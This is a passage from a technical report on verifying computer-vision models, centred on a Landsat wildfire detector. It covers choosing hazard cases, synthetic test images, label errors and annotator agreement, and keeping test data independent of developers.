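Six experts tested the checklist on stereo vision, which works out distances from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant and looked for them in three widely used datasets. KITTI, a set of 194 image pairs from German roads, contained 76 of the hazards, or 26%. Two indoor Middlebury sets contained 57 and 34. The one with 57 had only 23 image pairs, so a dataset's size is a poor guide to how many hazards it covers. All three sets lacked many effects involving several light sources, the air or the sensor. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, likewise concludes that existing stereo datasets concentrate on standard situations.

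The hazards made the task harder. The experts outlined the affected areas, and six algorithms had error rates there between 1.05 and 2.23 times those for the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random positions had roughly average error rates, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. Hard cases are often hard to label as well, and the KITTI results were erratic because the laser scanner that measured the true distances also fails on reflections and very dark materials. The scanner supplied a distance for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the hazard areas.

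To build a dataset from the checklist, the WildDash team reduced the relevant entries to ten groups, including blur, overexposure, a dirty windscreen, and "particles" such as fog and snow. It then selected about 1,800 candidate frames from dashcam videos and graded each hazard in each frame as absent, low or high. A model trained on Cityscapes, a popular collection of mainly German street scenes, scored 64% on Cityscapes and 15% on WildDash. A model trained on 18,000 images from around the world scored 30% on WildDash. These scores are averages of intersection over union, the overlap score that the wildfire developers used.

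The grades let users calculate how much each hazard affects a model:

impact = 1 − min(S_low, S_high) / max(S_none, S_low)

Here S_none, S_low and S_high are the model's scores on images with each grade of the hazard. For the better model, overexposure had an impact of 47% and underexposure 34%. The formula divides the lower of two scores by the higher of two, so random variation alone tends to produce an apparent loss, and the smaller figures may not reflect a real effect. Blur, for example, had an impact of 8%, although the model scored higher on heavily blurred images (32.8%) than on sharp ones (31.0%). A team using this method should publish the three scores as well.

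The 2022 dataset has 5,032 scenes, and its makers added a significance test. For a model trained without any of these scenes, seven of the ten hazards reduced performance by more than chance would readily explain. The largest reduction, 47%, came from altered road surfaces, such as those covered by snow or water. The result for "variations" (unusual vehicles and clothing) was inconclusive because only about 25 frames showed them strongly. Zendel and colleagues also trained classifiers to find hazardous frames automatically, which cut the search effort roughly tenfold for six hazards. The classifier for variations labelled 94% of its test frames correctly but missed all four that showed a strong variation.

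That result shows the checklist's main gap. Guide words are useful for identifying physical effects such as glare, but no list of optical effects can cover the open-ended variety of strange objects in the world. A checklist also covers hazards mostly one at a time, so the team still has to choose which to combine.

### Look-alikes and incident records

People who use the existing technology know many of the objects that cause it to make errors. For fire detection, the verification team could ask satellite analysts and fire crews which false alarms they see most often, and then work out what each shares with a fire. Hot roofs and furnaces emit infrared radiation, while metal, glass and water can reflect enough sunlight to look hot. Gas flares are real flames but not wildfires. The team can find many of these sites in industrial registers and on maps. For reflective sites, it can then choose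 image dates when the sun and camera angles should produce a reflection.

Each look-alike still has to occur in the operating domain. Flares matter little in Oregon, which produces almost no oil. The team that chose North Dakota for its farmland could have found many flares in the oil field in the west of the state. Those examples would be useful if the operators wanted to extend the detector's use.

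The Australian research organisation SmartSat CRC reports in *Inside the XPRIZE Wildfire Finals in Sydney* (2026) that false alarms dominated conversations with fire chiefs, who do not want to send a helicopter to confirm every alert. Dataset builders should also ask experts about fires that do not look like typical fires. Mayday.ai, a finalist in that competition, found that eucalyptus canopy and weak early flames can suppress the heat signal that many detectors depend on. Its own system looks for columns of smoke first.

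Expert knowledge comes from earlier systems and human eyesight, so it may miss things that only a neural network confuses with fire. A team can also take reports of accidents or late detections, reconstruct what the sensor would have received, and find or recreate matching images. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) cites Adver-City, a simulated dataset that rebuilds dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. Incident records have a similar limitation to expert knowledge, because accident reports describe where human drivers crash, which may not be where a camera fails. They also omit unrecorded near misses and false alarms.

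Car makers have much fuller records of their own systems. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how Waymo uses a second model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles and feeds those cases into a simulator for further training. A verification team can use such edge cases to identify types of failure, but it needs new examples of each type because developers may already have used the original recordings.

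### Staging the situation

If a situation is rare but safe to create, the team can stage it and record it with the real sensor. *Visual-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (Alves Ferreira Neto, 2022) describes an off-road track built to imitate an open-pit mine. A vehicle with eight cameras drove along it, including at night and in dust. The dataset has almost 12,000 images, including some from unpaved roads around Salvador, Brazil. Because the same track appears with and without dust, a drop in performance is easier to attribute to the dust than in footage from different mines.

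For fire, the equivalent is a planned burn timed to a satellite pass. The fire service knows where and when the fire was lit, and a drone can record its size as the satellite passes. The team could vary one factor at a time, such as the size of the fire or the tree cover above it.

The closest recent example is the final of XPRIZE Wildfire, an $11 million competition. According to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026), eight teams spent much of April 2026 trying to detect every planned burn and bushfire across New South Wales, which covers more than 800,000 square kilometres, and to identify false positives. XPRIZE asked them to detect each fire within one minute and describe its behaviour within ten. The semifinals were easier to arrange because they used historical fire data, as Imperial College London's *Imperial-led team advances to XPRIZE Wildfires final* explains.

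The finals were a strong test of complete systems, but they would not replace a set of edge cases for a perception component. The weather and the fire service's schedule determined which fires the teams faced, and all the fires were in one state during a single fortnight. Several teams combined many sources of information. Ember Guard's include social media, so a correct alert does not prove that its image model detected the fire. SmartSat CRC, which supports one finalist and has links to another, had already concluded by 19 May that the underlying technology works, although judging was still under way.

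Sources also differ on the target size. XPRIZE specifies fires of 10 square metres or smaller, while SmartSat CRC refers to a "10-metre fire", which would cover 100 square metres if it were square. Both are far below the 30-metre minimum in the wildfire detector's condition table. Missing such a fire at the XPRIZE finals would therefore not count against the detector's requirements, but it would show operators how much they lose by excluding smaller fires.

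FireSat imaged the roadside fire in Oregon by chance, so the image is not a staged test either. FireSat's detections could still help a verification team find small fires that are missing from FIRMS.

Staged tests leave out situations that are too dangerous to stage. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a small child crossing in front of a fast car. Fire services light planned burns in mild weather, when they can control them, so data from these burns includes few of the wind-driven fires that destroy towns.

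### Edited, simulated and generated images

Synthetic images can fill some of these gaps. The simplest kind is an edited photograph. If a model detects a fire in the original but misses it after the team adds thin haze, the haze caused the failure, because nothing else changed. A pair of real photographs would give weaker evidence because they would differ in other ways too.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) uses the CV-HAZOP list to decide which image edits matter for safety. The list had grown to 1,470 entries by then, and 954 remained after excluding those unrelated to the image, such as faults in the algorithm. The paper tries its approach on eight edits, so most of the entries have no corresponding edit. The principle in its title also helps check whether an edit is too strong, because a model's failure to find an object means little if people can no longer see it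 either.

Editing a fire into a satellite image requires some physics. If a fire fills a fraction f of a pixel, the radiation that reaches the sensor from that pixel is approximately

L = (1 − f) × L_ground + f × L_fire

A fire of 10 square metres fills 1.1% of a 30-metre Landsat pixel. In the longer of the detector's two short-wave infrared bands, flames at about 1,000 kelvin are several hundred times brighter than sunlit ground, so this fraction would make the pixel several times brighter. A team could insert simulated fires of many sizes into images of Oregon and find the size at which detection begins. But the test would probably be too easy if it left out smoke, sensor saturation and the blurring of light into neighbouring pixels.

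Simulators build the entire scene, with exact labels for every pixel. As with any altered image, the team must show that the differences from reality do not matter. Hawkins and colleagues also want the team to record the simulator's settings, and they add that the simulator may need its own approval process. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) warns that a realistic appearance is not enough, because the pixel statistics of synthetic and real images may differ in ways that people do not notice but that affect a network.

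One way to measure the gap between real and synthetic images is to train a classifier to tell them apart. If it does no better than guessing, the gap is too small for that classifier to detect. Another way is to pass both sets through a neural network and compare the averages and spread of its internal measurements, which summarise features such as texture. Both methods compare the images overall, so a simulator could do well on them and still get the one effect that matters wrong.

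A more direct method is to recreate real scenes in the simulator and compare the model's errors. Suppose a team has 200 real images of pedestrians in fog and a synthetic copy of each, and the model misses 20 pedestrians, or 10%, in each set. If only five of the missed pedestrians are the same, the model is mostly failing for different reasons, since chance alone would produce an overlap of about two. The synthetic images could then give a fair estimate of the miss rate in these scenes but be a poor guide to which pedestrians the model would miss in the real ones.

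This comparison needs some real examples of the condition. Alves Ferreira Neto tested models on real dust, darkness and rain, and separately on synthetic fog and noise. The synthetic fog results show how the models respond to that edit, but without real fog from the same track, they are weak evidence of how the models would perform in a foggy mine.

EASA similarly writes in its 2024 concept paper that test data should "ideally" be real, with synthetic data as a complement where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope. Real data contain the sensor's actual faults, including ones that nobody thought to simulate. If the developers and the verification team rely on the same simulator, its mistakes may appear in both the training and test data, much as one algorithm's errors appeared in both the wildfire developers' training and test labels.

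EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks that developers train to reproduce a slower, more detailed computer model. The detailed model's output is the right answer by definition, so the test data can consist entirely of that output. The preference for real data is likely to influence the coming rules, because EASA is basing them on the same paper.

Generative models have made synthetic scenes much cheaper to produce. Abbaspour and colleagues describe systems such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos as learned simulators that a vehicle can use to simulate possible futures and detect hazards before they occur. Generated scenes are promising for training and for suggesting situations to test, but they are weaker as verification evidence because the generator learns from recorded footage, which contains few examples of the rare combinations the team wants. The generator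 may produce a convincing icy road that reflects headlights in a physically impossible way.

The problem is greater for the wildfire detector because two of its three bands are short-wave infrared, and a generator trained on ordinary video has learned nothing about how bright a fire is in those bands. The generator's aerial fire scenes could look realistic and still be useless as input. Until someone has compared a model's errors on generated and real examples of a condition, a failure on a generated scene is best treated as a reason to look for a real example, and a pass as almost no evidence that the model can handle the condition.

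### Searching for the model's own failures

All these methods rely on someone's idea of what is difficult. A team with access to the finished model can also run it on a large unlabelled archive and pick out suspicious results, such as low confidence, disagreement with another detector, or an answer that changes when the image is shifted by a few pixels. People then check only those images. For the wildfire detector, the team could start with every tile over Oregon on which the model and FIRMS disagree.

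A verification program can also search for edge cases mathematically. It treats a neural network as a set of equations and tries either to prove that a property holds for a whole range of inputs or to find a counterexample. *veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022) describes work in progress to apply this method to an airborne wildfire detector from the Israeli company Elbit Systems, which contains two neural networks. The team wanted to prove that if the detector recognises a fire, it will still recognise it when the fire becomes more intense. A proof would cover only their mathematical definition of "more intense", which might include brighter pixels but not the extra smoke.

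Searching for errors can be much more efficient than sampling at random. Suppose a detector is wrong on 1,000 tiles in an archive of a million, an error rate of 0.1%. People who check 500 random tiles would find an average of 0.5 errors. If they instead check the 500 most suspicious tiles and 100 turn out to be errors, they have found 200 times as many for the same effort.

The 20% error rate in those 500 tiles, however, does not measure how often the detector fails in service, because it depends on how the search selected the tiles. The set is also biased against the detector used to select it. A second detector with the same overall error rate but different weaknesses might get only five of the 500 wrong and appear 20 times better. Models do differ in their weaknesses. On the WildDash leaderboard, three models lose 22%, 29% and 42% of their scores on images with fog, rain or snow. Retraining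 causes the same problem, because a new version may avoid the old failures but have others that the set does not contain.

A search based on disagreement misses images where the model and FIRMS both miss a fire, or where the model is confidently wrong in the same way as its comparison. It is therefore worth checking a random sample of the tiles that the search did not flag. If every tile has a known chance of selection, the team can also reweight the results to estimate the overall error rate, as it would for any deliberately oversampled stratum.

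The team should fix its main verification set before it runs the model and keep the cases from the search separate, to limit how closely the set is tuned to that model. It can also pool failures from several models with different designs and training data. The most useful result of a search is often a description of what the failures have in common. For instance, if many of the wildfire detector's false alarms were metal roofs on hot afternoons, the team could make such roofs a separate stratum, choose 100 at random across Oregon and obtain new images of them. It could use the same sample to test the next version of the detector, as long as the developers had not seen it.

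## Labelling the data: how the right answers are established

New images of hot metal roofs help test the wildfire detector only if someone can tell which of them show a fire. An image's reference label, often called ground truth, is the answer that testers treat as correct. It comes from a person, another instrument or an algorithm, and any of these can be wrong. If a verification team collects images of new places but labels them with the algorithm that labelled the training data, only the images are independent.

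With public data, the training and test labels can easily come from the same source. *Analyzing Multispectral Satellite Imagery of South American Wildfires Using Deep Learning* (2022) describes a fire detector that its developers trained on images of Ecuador and tested on images of Guyana and Suriname. But all the labels came from one database, where annotators had drawn some and a published rule had generated the rest.

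### How copied errors produce a perfect score

Researchers use algorithmic labels because satellite archives are too large to label by hand. IEEE DataPort's *A Large-Scale Dataset for Active Fire Detection/Segmentation (Landsat-8)*, the source of the wildfire detector's training data, drew on more than 31,000 images. The labels in such collections usually come from threshold rules. *Land8Fire* (2025) sets out a widely used one by Wilfrid Schroeder and colleagues, which treats a pixel as certain fire if

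ρ₇ / ρ₅ > 2.5, ρ₇ − ρ₅ > 0.3 and ρ₇ > 0.5

Here ρ₇ is the pixel's brightness in the longer short-wave infrared band and ρ₅ is its brightness in the near infrared, both on a scale where 1 means the surface appears to reflect all the sunlight reaching it. Flames are very bright in the first band and much less bright in the second. But a furnace or roof with ρ₇ = 0.6 and ρ₅ = 0.2 would also meet all three conditions. According to *Land8Fire*, fixed thresholds often mislabel highly reflective surfaces, such as cities and deserts, as fire.

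Suppose 20 of 1,000 test tiles show hot roofs, and the rule has labelled all 20 as fire. If a model learned the same mistake from its training labels, it will mark the roofs as fire, and the test will count 20 correct detections and no false alarms. The test will count 20 misses against a better model that ignores the roofs, so developers who trust the score will choose the worse model. Having the same errors in the training and test labels may explain the wildfire detector's perfect false-alarm score in internal testing.

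A larger experiment shows how much the choice of labels can matter. De Almeida Pereira, Fusioka and colleagues (2021), in *Active Fire Detection in Landsat-8 Imagery*, released a worldwide collection in which three threshold rules labelled most of the images and an expert labelled a separate set by hand. Fusioka (2021), in *Detecção de fogo ativo por aprendizado profundo em imagens provenientes do satélite*, trained networks on the rules' labels and scored them on both the rule-labelled and the hand-labelled images. The table gives the results for one network trained on labels from a rule by Murphy and colleagues. Precision is the share of pixels the network or rule marks as fire that are also labelled as fire, and recall is the share of labelled fire pixels that it finds.

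| What was scored | Scored against | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The Murphy rule's labels | 92.6% | 95.1% |
| Network | The expert's labels | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| The Murphy rule itself | The expert's labels | 76.6% | 96.1% |

The two sets contain different images, which may explain part of the drop. However, the network's precision against the expert is almost the same as the rule's, as we would expect if the network had learned to repeat the rule's false alarms. In an image of Milan, all three rules and the network shown with them reported fires that did not exist.

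Networks do not always reproduce their training labels so closely. The Schroeder rule found 70.2% of the pixels the expert had marked as fire, while a network trained on the rule's labels found 88.4% with almost the same precision. A test that used the rule's labels would have counted many of those extra fire pixels as false alarms, so dependent labels can hide improvements as well as errors.

### Ways to obtain better labels

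A second image can help establish the right label when the test image is unclear. For *30m resolution Global Annual Burned Area Mapping based on Landsat images* (2018), experts checked confusing pixels against other Landsat images or finer images taken on the nearest available date. This works for burned land because a scar lasts for weeks or months. An active fire can move or go out within hours, so the second image must be taken at almost the same time, for example by a drone flying during the satellite's pass.

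Fusioka also suggests using older and newer images from the same satellite to remove persistent false fires, since a wildfire is very unlikely to burn in one spot for several months, while a factory roof will still be there. For the Tokyo images, this would be an easy way to check almost every detection.

Field observers can see what is burning, but fire services keep records for their own purposes, and the outlines may be rough. *TS-SatFire* (2024) reports that official American fire perimeters, which come partly from fieldwork, are very inaccurate early in a fire and in some areas include a lot of unburned land, while satellite detections miss burned areas. Its training labels combine both sources. For each test fire, the researchers inspected the images and chose either the combination or the satellite detections alone. *CaBuAr* (2024), a set of burned areas in California, also reports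 outlines that seemed too large, and it excludes images with defects likely to affect results. Discarding images can make a test easier if the hardest fires are also the hardest to outline, so a verification team should report what it removed.

Labels made by eye contain fewer careless mistakes when several people label each image. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a bush-fire dataset in which at least three people agree on every label. If three annotators each mislabel 5% of images independently, their majority vote will be wrong on only 0.7%. The errors are rarely independent, though, because an ambiguous image tends to confuse everyone. For those images, it is better for the annotators to discuss their disagreements and agree on an answer, a process called adjudication. AMLAS cites a study of eye scans in which one model's measured errors fell by 30% when labels adjudicated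 by three specialists replaced the same specialists' majority vote.

Annotators should also work without seeing the existing labels or the model's output, because people tend to accept an outline that looks plausible. *Land8Fire* improved on earlier data by having a single annotator correct the Schroeder rule's masks, but the annotator worked from those masks rather than labelling the images independently. The annotator repeated a small batch several weeks later, which checks consistency but can't detect a mistake made both times.

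In *A Sentinel-2 benchmark dataset for deep-learning active-fire segmentation* (Mitra, Narimani and Farajpoor, 2026), a study of large fires in California, an analyst reviewed 233 test images in random order without seeing the labelling rule's masks, and could mark areas as uncertain. The analyst could not confirm any fire in about 30% of the images that the rule had labelled as containing fire. Those images held only about 1% of the rule's fire pixels, so they would barely affect a score that counts pixels. They would matter more to an alert service, because each one could send a crew to a fire that may not exist. The analyst may have overlooked some small fires, and nobody checked on the ground.

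If a full review costs too much, experts can check a random subset, which AMLAS also recommends. If they check 300 labels and find six wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. The team should sample the "fire" and "no fire" labels separately, because if only 1% of labels are "fire", a simple random sample of 300 will contain only about three of them.

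### Measuring agreement between annotators

The analyst and the rule in the California study agreed on whether fire was present in 89.7% of the images. That sounds reassuring beside the 30% of unconfirmed fires, but most of the images had no fire in them, and it is easy to agree about those. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected if each annotator assigned labels at random, in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 tiles:

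| | B labels "fire" | B labels "no fire" |
|---|---|---|
| A labels "fire" | 30 | 20 |
| A labels "no fire" | 10 | 940 |

Annotators A and B agree on 97% of the tiles. A labels 5% as fire and B labels 4%, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.914. Kappa is (0.97 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or 0.65. It is modest because, as the table shows, the annotators agreed on only half of the 60 tiles that at least one of them labelled as fire.

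Kappa also depends on how common fires are. If half the tiles contained fire and the annotators still agreed on 97%, kappa would be about 0.94. A team should therefore publish the table along with the coefficient. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two people following the same misleading instructions will also agree.

### How label errors limit what a test can measure

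Suppose that a model disagrees with 1% of the reference labels, and that 2% of the labels are wrong. It is tempting to report an error rate of 1%, or to assume that label errors have made the model look worse than it is. For yes-or-no answers, the true error rate is

e = d − q + 2s

where d is the measured rate, q is the share of wrong labels, and s is the share of images on which the model and the label are both wrong. With these figures, e could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. The table shows three possibilities for a test of 10,000 images with 200 wrong labels.

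| Wrong labels the model matched | Wrong labels the model contradicted | Other model errors | Measured errors | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

A perfect model would have disagreed with all 200 wrong labels, giving it a measured error rate of 2%. A measured rate of 1% therefore means that the model shares at least half of the labels' mistakes, which strongly suggests that these mistakes have a common source.

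Teams often respond to a poor result by rechecking only the images where the model and label disagree. In the first row of the table, this would show that all 100 measured errors were labelling mistakes and give the model a perfect score, although it is wrong on 100 other images where the label has the same wrong answer. A fair recheck also has to include a random sample of the images where the model and label agree.

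Label errors distort test results more when the event is rare. If 100 of 10,000 tiles contain a fire and the labels wrongly show fire in 0.5% of the others, there will be about 50 false fire labels. A perfect detector would then appear to find only 100 of 150 fires, or 67%, and fail a 95% requirement.

Errors in position can add up too. The wildfire team allowed its labels the same 6-pixel tolerance as the model. If a label lies 5 pixels outside the fire and the model marks a point 5 pixels beyond the label, the model passes. On Landsat images, that point could be 300 metres from the fire, but the service allows only 200. If the labels were accurate to one pixel, the team could reduce the model's tolerance by one pixel to compensate and still have a meaningful test.

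### The 921 detections over Oregon

The wildfire team faced many of these problems in its simulated satellite pass over Oregon. The images were real Landsat-8 data, and the detector made 921 separate detections. Hawkins and colleagues wanted to check these against the fires FIRMS recorded for the same place and date, but decided that FIRMS was not a reliable reference because its VIIRS sensor had imaged the area at a significantly different time.

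VIIRS passes in the early afternoon and Landsat-8 in mid-morning. In the three hours between the passes, a fire front moving at half a kilometre an hour travels 1.5 km, or 50 Landsat pixels. Simultaneous images would have only partly solved the problem, because a VIIRS fire pixel is 375 metres wide, about twice the model's permitted position error.

The team inspected the detections by eye instead. They displayed the infrared bands so that active fire appeared bright blue, but some pixels were darker or duller and might or might not have been fire. Because judging these pixels was subjective, the team counted the errors under three sets of rules.

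| Reading | Dull blue pixels the model left unmarked | Small, isolated patches the model marked | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Not fire | Fire if bright or medium blue | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | Possibly fire, depending on brightness | Possibly not fire if dull; not fire if bright but in a built-up area | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | Fire, even if very dark | Possibly not fire if medium blue | 7 | 96 |

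Misses were below 1% under all three readings, so the conclusion that the model found at least 95% of the visible fires holds under each of them. The result for false alarms depends on the reading. Hawkins and colleagues write that the model met the limit of 52 a month under the generous and moderate readings and "marginally missed" it under the critical one.

That is too favourable to the model. The 96 false alarms came from a single pass, yet they exceed the limit of 52 for a whole month by 85%. Even two passes with 27 false alarms each would exceed it. Based on the planned orbits, eight satellites would make roughly 80 daytime passes a month over some part of Oregon. Many of those would cross fewer fires than the simulated pass, but there is little reason to expect a monthly total below 52 except under the generous reading.

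The units do not match either. The 921 detections in one pass are nearly a fifth of the 5,000 or so that FIRMS makes across the United States in a month, so many were probably separate patches of the same fires. The model's written requirement counts something else again, the number of frames in which it reports a fire when there is none. Comparing shares avoids some of the difficulty. About 1% of FIRMS detections are false, compared with 2.9% of the model's under the moderate reading and 10.4% under the critical one. (The published figures are 2.85% and 9.44%, apparently because the false alarms were added to the 921 detections that already included them.)

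A deeper flaw in the readings as labelling rules is that the right answer depends on the model's output. Under the critical reading, a very dark pixel counts as fire if the model did not mark it, while a brighter patch may not count as fire if the model did, so no single brightness threshold gives both answers. The generous reading settles every doubtful case in the model's favour, so its zeros mean only that the team found no unmistakable errors. Publishing all three readings was still much better than choosing one, because readers can see how far the result depends on judgement.

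A team can avoid most of this by fixing its labelling rules before anyone runs the model. For the Oregon images, the rules would specify brightness values instead of shades of blue, a minimum size for a fire, the distance at which two patches count as one fire, and how to treat hot spots in towns. They would also define a false alarm in the same unit as the requirement. At least two people would then label the images, marking cases that the rules do not settle as "uncertain", and the team would date and store the labels. After running the model, the team could calculate the result twice, once with the uncertain cases counted in the model's favour and once with them counted against it. If the model passed only with those cases in its favour, the team would need better evidence about them.

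BSI's *Artificial intelligence data quality for analytics and machine learning* gives general guidance on organising the labelling of training data, and its scope includes evaluation data. The people who know the sensor and the service have to define what counts as a fire.

### Labels from large vision models

Large vision models can now outline objects that a user names in words, which makes labelling much cheaper. Mitra and colleagues mention related work from 2026 that explored using one such model, SAM 3, to refine farmland boundaries in aerial photographs. Using a model to outline something a person has already identified is fairly safe. Letting it decide whether the object is there brings back the problem of the Landsat-8 rules, but with errors that are harder to predict. A threshold rule is at least short enough for an engineer to read and work out why it mislabels a roof.

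The model under test may share the labelling model's errors if its developers used that same model to label their training data or built their detector on top of it. Even models from different companies may have learned from many of the same photographs. Agreement between two vision models is therefore not equivalent to agreement between two independent annotators, and a high kappa may partly reflect shared errors.

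Suppose a detector and a labelling model are each wrong on 300 of 10,000 images. If they make the same mistake on 240 of those images, they will disagree on only 120, and scoring the detector against the model's labels will give an error rate of 1.2% instead of 3%. People can correct this estimate by labelling 620 images instead of all 10,000. They could check all 120 disagreements, which would include 60 detector errors, and a random 500 of the 9,880 agreements, which would include about 12 more. Scaled up to all the agreements, those 12 represent about 237 shared errors, which brings the estimated error rate back to 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8% to 4.7%.

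This check works only if the annotators can recognise a mistake. The detector, the vision model and the annotator may all mistake a hot roof in a false-colour infrared image for a fire. For the urban images, the annotators would need evidence that neither model had used, such as a map of industrial sites, images from other months or information from a call to the local fire service.

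## Keeping the team and the data independent of the developers

A shared labelling rule may have hidden the wildfire detector's false alarms from its developers. Shared images, places, managers and plans can hide other faults, so a verification team has to decide how much separation from the developers it needs. The team then has to maintain that separation, often the harder task, while the developers repair the model and submit it for another test.

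### Degrees of independence

A project can separate its data, its people or both. The table gives two degrees of each, with the weaker one first.

| Separation | What it prevents | What the two sides may still share |
|---|---|---|
| No shared samples | Testing on exact copies of training images | Neighbouring tiles, consecutive video frames |
| No shared events or sources | Testing on near copies, such as another view of the same fire | One team's habits in choosing and labelling images |
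| A separate team | Developers choosing or seeing the test images | Managers, deadlines, tools, the condition table |
| A separate organisation | One manager with a release date controlling both teams | Public archives, published methods, the safety requirements |

Splitting a dataset by individual sample does little to make the test set independent when the samples come in clusters. Suppose each fire in a collection spreads over four tiles, and the developers move a random 10% of all tiles into the test set. No tile appears twice, so the split satisfies the rule in the University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* that test data must be disjoint from the learning data. But 99.9% of the test tiles will have at least one other tile from the same fire in the training set.

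Even an outside organisation may test on data that is not independent, because it can download its images from the public collection the developers used for training. The wildfire verification team avoided this by choosing new regions.

### What AMLAS and EASA ask for

AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, requires all verification to be "sufficiently independent" of development, with more independence for more critical models. For a medical model, the first step might be to take development and verification data from different hospitals. A more critical model may also need separate teams or organisations for development and verification. AMLAS doesn't specify how much independence each level of criticality requires, so each project has to justify its own choice.

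The verification team must also keep a log of the steps it took to stop its data reaching the developers. The safety case cites this log as evidence for the claim that verification was independent. To be useful to a reviewer, the log should list everyone who had access to the images, every model version tested, and everything the team told the developers afterwards.

EASA asks for less in its 2024 concept paper. Under means of compliance (MOC) DM-07-5, it expects applicants with safety-related applications to allocate test data independently of the training and validation data, which it explains as having no data point in common. For more critical applications, applicants should write and meet stricter requirements. The passage does not mention a separate team, so a company could meet the stated minimum by splitting its own images at random.

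EASA also expects applicants to run the same test set on the trained model and again after engineers have converted it to run on the aircraft's hardware. The second run mainly checks that the conversion hasn't affected the model's performance, so it reveals little that developers could exploit. It would reveal more if engineers kept adjusting the conversion until the score recovered.

### Xwing's custody procedure

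Xwing, a San Francisco company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, proposed a more detailed arrangement for a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a process that works like this:

1. A certification team within the company controls every data collection campaign, or shares control with engineers whom the FAA has authorised to approve technical data.
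2. The team keeps part of the data from each campaign and releases the rest to the developers.
3. It splits the data by whole landings, so that no landing sequence supplies images to both sides.
4. The company tracks every version of the data and computes a hash for it, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file.
5. The developers train a model and hand it over, and the certification team runs it on the data it has kept.
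6. The team returns the results. After a failure, it may describe the general conditions in which the model failed, but developers may not train on the failed cases themselves.

The certification team takes its share of the data before the developers receive any, so the developers never have to ignore images they have already seen. In the published example, the developers had 27,509 real images from 55 flights and 5,000 synthetic ones. The certification set had 3,488 real images from nine other flights. Because these images come from so few flights, they provide less information than their number suggests.

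The procedure controls access well, but both sets come from the same campaigns, so if none of the flights encountered snow, neither set will contain any. An internal team also answers to the company that wants the approval, which is a reason to involve the FAA's representatives.

Durand and colleagues propose having the applicant confirm that no certification image was used in development, yet they consider records of the training data less critical for certification. An outsider can't check for overlap without those records.

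### One team and two sets of fires

In the wildfire project, one team built both datasets for the burnt-area model, using different fires for each. Fixing the split before modelling began was important, because a team that had already seen some results might, even unintentionally, put the awkward fires in the training set. The University of York acknowledges that the verification set was "not truly independent". It justifies the lighter approach because there is no direct danger to life, staff have time to check the maps before delivery, and the company can correct the software on the ground after launch.

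The project's later tests suggest that this arrangement missed one kind of error. When the team tested the whole system under more extreme conditions, the model detected burn damage beneath thick smoke and cloud where there was none. Splitting by fire could not have exposed this error reliably, because both halves of the data were skewed towards clear skies, as the team knew. A second team might have looked for smoke, just as the fire detector's outside team looked for a very large city, but it might also have downloaded the same clear images, which are the easiest to label.

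### Places the model already knows

Even different events can share a location. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), by Adam Lilja and colleagues, measures the effect of this overlap in driving data. The models it studies use a car's sensors to map the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around it. Researchers usually train and test such models on nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2, recorded in six American cities.

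The makers of both datasets split them by driving sequence. This is reasonable for detecting other vehicles, which will have moved by the next drive. But roads don't move, and the recording cars drove the same ones repeatedly. Lilja and colleagues therefore split the data again by location and retrained the models. The table shows the results for MapTRv2, the best camera-based model on nuScenes, on a 100-point accuracy scale.

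| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test samples within 5 metres of a training sample, original split | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| Test samples within 5 metres of a training sample, split by location | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| MapTRv2 score, original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| MapTRv2 score, split by location | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| MapTRv2 score, whole cities or districts held out | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Across the models tested, average scores were more than 35 points lower on nuScenes and 12 lower on Argoverse 2 with the split by location than with the original split. Each split also changes the training data, so the drop may not be entirely due to the roads being unfamiliar. But other results strongly suggest memorisation. One model trained on the original nuScenes split drew a side road that was not visible in any of its camera images. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames raised its score by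 up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by no more than 0.7 on the split by location.

The ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Researchers could therefore have used the original split to choose the best model, but not to decide whether it performed well enough on unfamiliar streets to meet a safety requirement. Some conclusions about design also changed. For example, training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as an extra task had appeared to improve it on nuScenes, but made little difference with the new split.

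A test set can sometimes include places used in training without causing data leakage. Xwing deliberately trains on every runway where it expects its aircraft to land, including those at 65 airports its cargo airline serves, and calls this "healthy" overfitting. A test on those runways represents the planned operation as long as the images come from new flights, but it does not support claims about unfamiliar airports. As in the dispute over held-out regions, the right distance between training and test sites depends on where the component will be used.

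A verification team can check whether test images overlap with the training data without showing the developers any test images. The developers give the team a list of the place, date, sensor and source of every training image. For each test image, the team finds the nearest training image in space and time, then reports the distances alongside the score. If the score falls steadily as the distance grows, the model probably relies on places that appear in its training data. The team can also compare image fingerprints designed to stay similar after cropping or compression, since an ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel changes.

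### Pretrained models and common archives

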